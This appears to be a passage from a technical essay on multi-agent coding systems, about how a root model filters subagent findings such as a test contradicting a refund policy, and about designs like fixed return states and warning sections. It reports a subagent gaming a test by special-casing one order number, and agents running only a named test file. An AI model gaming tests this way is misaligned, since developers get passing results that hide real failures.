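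A good request should include the evidence behind it. When Feng and colleagues removed one part of the message at a time, leaving out the evidence lowered success on GAIA2 the most. For the refund test, the evidence would be the two conflicting lines. The messages also needn't be expensive. On GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V3.2, the system cost roughly $0.10 per task in total, and messages made up about 9% of that. AOrchestra, which revises its plans only between subagents, cost about $0.17 per task.

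### Orders that leave room for discoveries

A subagent can report only the conflicts it finds, and the root model's orders may keep it from finding them. Yan writes that Devin's managers, the agents that direct other Devins, gave overly prescriptive orders by default because their training had involved delegating small tasks. This backfires when the manager has little context on the code. If the root model tells the implementer to "extend the refund limit to 45 days", the order assumes that the test is right and gives the implementer no reason to open the policy file.

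Managers also assumed that their child agents had information they had never been given. A root model might expect the reviewer to have seen a remark the developer made an hour ago, and take the reviewer's silence as agreement. Child agents didn't pass discoveries upward by default either, so each side could wrongly rely on the other to share information.

Cognition worked on each of these problems but hasn't published figures for them. Yan reports on a different arrangement, in which a coding model consults a stronger one. It worked better when the coding model asked a broad question, such as "what should I do?", and the stronger model offered advice beyond the question. A root model could similarly end each assignment with an open question, such as whether anything the subagent saw suggests that the task itself is wrong.

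That wouldn't help much if the subagent is too weak to notice. Cognition's SWE-1.5, a fast but less capable model, wasn't good enough at deciding when to consult a stronger one. Yan thinks better training would fix this. Feng and colleagues trained a small root model on its subagents' requests, which raised its GAIA2 success rate from 43.8% to 49.2%. About half of that gain remained when they trained it only on its successful runs, without the requests. They didn't train the subagents to make better requests, which would be closer to what Yan is asking for.

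### Fixed return states

A simpler remedy is to make every subagent finish by choosing from a short list of outcomes. The best-known example is Superpowers, a free set of instructions that works with Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents. The project's page, *Superpowers*, credits it to Jesse Vincent and his colleagues at Prime Radiant. Anthropic's *Superpowers* listing shows just over a million installs, though that doesn't measure how well the instructions work.

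Vincent, in *subagent-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)*, gives implementers four possible return states:

- **Done:** the work is complete and ready for review.
- **Done with concerns:** the work is complete, but the implementer has doubts about it.
- **Needs context:** the implementer lacks information that the root model may have.
- **Blocked:** the implementer can't complete the task.

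Each state determines what the root model does next. The root model has to read any concerns before continuing, and settle those about correctness or scope before the review. If the implementer is blocked, the root model can provide more context, use a stronger model, split the task or correct the plan, but it can't have the same model retry without changing anything. The implementer is also told in its instructions that it won't be penalized for escalating.

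With these states, the refund implementer could return "done with concerns" and mention its objection about the policy without interrupting its report on the tests. But the same state also covers a remark that a file is getting long. A fifth state, such as "request conflicts with project", would make the objection harder to mistake for a comment about the code.

A subagent still has to notice the problem before it can choose the right state. Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the Superpowers project's account of its own tests. In those tests, every implementer's code crashed on the same input, which the specification implied but never named. In another test, the task named one test file, and agents ran only that file in 11 of 12 runs. Yan's overly prescriptive managers create the same danger. Superpowers now tells agents to run the whole suite and report every failure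 by name, including those they didn't cause.

In August 2026, Superpowers changed how its root model handles a flawed plan. According to Releasebot, one session had been blocked for almost nine hours on a question that the root model could have decided. The root model now decides such questions itself and continues, recording its decision, the reason for it, and the likely consequences if it is wrong. It stops to ask only before a destructive action, a security-sensitive action, or a side effect outside its workspace that people normally expect to approve, or when the plan is so broken that every way forward is a guess.

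This adds a written record to the stated assumption described earlier. Vincent argues that a user can see and undo a wrong ruling, while a session that waits for an answer can waste the user's whole day. That seems right for a long job with many small ambiguities, but it is less convincing for a single question like the refund conflict, which the developer could settle quickly.

The rulings protect the developer only if the developer reads them. Vincent requires the final message to list every ruling in the order the root model made them. If the refund ruling comes after sixteen rulings about file names and formatting, the developer could easily miss it. It would help to sort the list by how serious a mistake in each ruling would be, which the root model has already written down.

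Superpowers also shows why developers should be careful about trusting designs that only seem to work. In March 2026, *Superpowers 5* (2026) introduced a subagent to review planning documents, and reported that it seemed to bring "a dramatic improvement" in their quality. About two weeks later, the release notes in *github obra/superpowers v5.0.6* announced its removal. In tests of five versions with five trials each, the review added about 25 minutes but didn't change the plans' quality scores. The trials were few, and the scores may not have captured rare but serious conflicts. But the four return states seem to have had even less testing.

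Extra subagents also make the work slower and more expensive. *Superpowers 6* (2026) reports that users' most common complaint is that the system uses so many tokens.

### A separate section for warnings about the request

Return states affect what the root model reads, but the developer reads only the final answer. The root model could put specification warnings in their own section at the top of that answer, before any report of passing tests, so that the refund objection would not end up as the fourth note in a list. Separating these warnings from ordinary findings would also make it easier to apply a lower threshold to them.

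Each entry should give the two things that conflict, where to find them, what the root model did in the meantime, and what the developer has to decide. It should also say how many attempts failed and how many subagents raised the objection independently, since merging reports removes those counts.

If the section appears in every answer, usually with the word "none", developers will learn to skip it. A better design would require the entry in every subagent's report, where the root model will read it each time, and show the section to the developer only when it isn't empty.

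The root model also needs a rule for what belongs there. Releasebot describes one in version 7 of Superpowers, released on 10 October 2026. Before work begins, a new subagent reads the design as if it were going to build it and lists the questions it would still need to ask. The root model answers what it can, makes minor decisions itself and labels them as its own. It then asks the user, in a single round, the questions whose answers would change what gets built. The same rule would work for warnings that appear later. The root model would report the refund conflict, but not a misspelled file name in the request.

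No published study seems to have tested a separate section for warnings. The closest evidence is ImpossibleBench's option to flag a task for human intervention, but nobody had to read the flag in that experiment. A better test would plant contradictions in some coding tasks and count how often warnings about them reach the developer, not just the root model. It should also include tasks without contradictions, to measure how many false warnings appear in the section.

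### Keeping a record of dropped findings

The root model could also keep a list of every finding it drops, with a reason for each. Vincent already requires a record when the root model overrules a reviewer, and forbids it from discarding findings silently. He warns that putting findings in a summary nobody reads amounts to discarding them silently.

In his own system, though, findings that the reviewer labels minor go into a working file, which a final reviewer checks and the root model later deletes. The list of rulings in the final message doesn't have to include these findings. If the refund reviewer labelled its objection minor because the code itself works, the developer might never see it.

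Showing the developer the full list would undo the filtering. In the earlier example with 40 findings, the developer would have to read the 32 or so that the strict filter drops as well as the ones it shows. A practical compromise is to put the list in a file and mention only the number of dropped findings in the answer. Labeling each dropped finding with a standard reason would make the file easier to search. Specification warnings are most likely to be among the findings marked "out of scope" or "contradicts the instructions", so a developer with little time could read only those.

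The root model writes these reasons, and if it has misunderstood an objection, it will still give a sensible-sounding reason for dropping it. Each entry should therefore include the subagent's original wording.

A record also lets a team check the filter by sampling. Suppose the team's root models drop 500 findings in a week, and an engineer reviews 50 of them at random. If 3 are good, the best estimate is that the filter dropped 30 good findings that week, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 80. At two minutes per finding, the check takes an hour and forty minutes.

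A simple random sample will often miss specification warnings because they are rare. If one dropped finding in 200 is a valid specification warning, a sample of 50 will contain none about 78% of the time. The engineer should review a much larger share of the findings marked as out of scope or contrary to the instructions, and only a few of the remarks about style.

Sampling usually comes too late to help the task being sampled. By the time an engineer finds the refund objection in last week's sample, the change may be live. But sampling gives the team a direct measure of what the filter loses, which the team can use to adjust the filter's instructions.

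### Talking to subagents directly

Some tools let the user access subagents directly, without going through the root model. In Claude Code's agent teams, each member has its own session, and the user can write to it there. Codex users can switch to a subagent's thread and read it. The user can then see everything the subagent wrote and ask it questions.

As with the logs, the developer has to know where to look, so direct access mainly helps someone who already suspects a problem. No one seems to have published data on how often it helps users find something the root model left out.

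Messaging a subagent directly can also leave the agents with different information. If the developer tells the reviewer that the returns period is now 60 days, the root model may keep using 30. Yan observes that agents wrongly assume they share information, which suggests that the reviewer may not pass this on. The developer should tell the root model as well, or the tool should copy the message to it.

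A narrower version would avoid most of the searching. The tool could show the user, word for word, any finding that a subagent marks as a specification warning. The root model could comment on the finding but not remove it. The warning would need only one model's approval, which the arithmetic supports for rare but valuable findings. The tool would have to limit the number of these messages, because subagents might start using the label for everything. It would also have to show clearly that the text comes from a subagent.

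### The refund answer, rewritten

| Design | What it preserves | Cost to the user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests during the work | Problems a subagent notices before it finishes | Little, unless the root model passes the question on | Tested; clear gains on GAIA2, almost none on SWE-bench |
| Fixed return states | A subagent's doubts at the end of its task | None directly | Widespread practice |
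| Separate section for specification warnings | Warnings that the root model recognises | A few lines when there is a warning | Proposal, with indirect support from ImpossibleBench |
| Record of dropped findings | Findings that the root model rejects | Time to read the record | Practice, in part |
| Sampling of dropped findings | An estimate of what the filter loses | An hour or two per check | Proposal |
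| Direct access to subagents | The subagents' own words | Time to find and read the right thread | Practice |

The separate section is probably the best single choice for the refund developer, because it puts the warning where the developer is already looking. It works best when the subagent has a return state for raising the objection and the system records whatever the root model leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

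In the refund example, the reviewer would mark its objection as a conflict in the request and cite the two lines. The root model would confirm the conflict, try the function on a different order, remove the implementer's special case and write something like this:

> **The refund test contradicts the refund policy, and I need you to decide which is right.**
>
> The test expects a full refund on day 45 (`test_refunds.py`, line 88). The policy allows refunds "within 30 days" (`refund-policy.txt`, line 4).
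>
> - If the policy is right, I'll change the test to expect a refusal. The function already refuses the refund.
> - If the test is right, I'll need the new limit so I can update the function and the policy file.
>
> The test still fails. A subagent got it to pass by adding a special case for that one order number, but the function would still have refused other customers on day 45, so I removed the special case. All the other tests pass.
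>
> I left out five style remarks from the reviewer, which are in `review-log.md`.

The developer can read this in under a minute and reply in one line. The message doesn't recommend either option, since nothing in the repository shows which is right. If the project's history had shown that the shop extended its returns period last week, the root model could have said so and suggested the second option.

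If the refund test were one of thirty tasks, the root model should finish whatever doesn't depend on the returns period and put the question at the top of its final message. If it stopped to wait for an answer instead, the developer might come back to a session that had been idle for nine hours.
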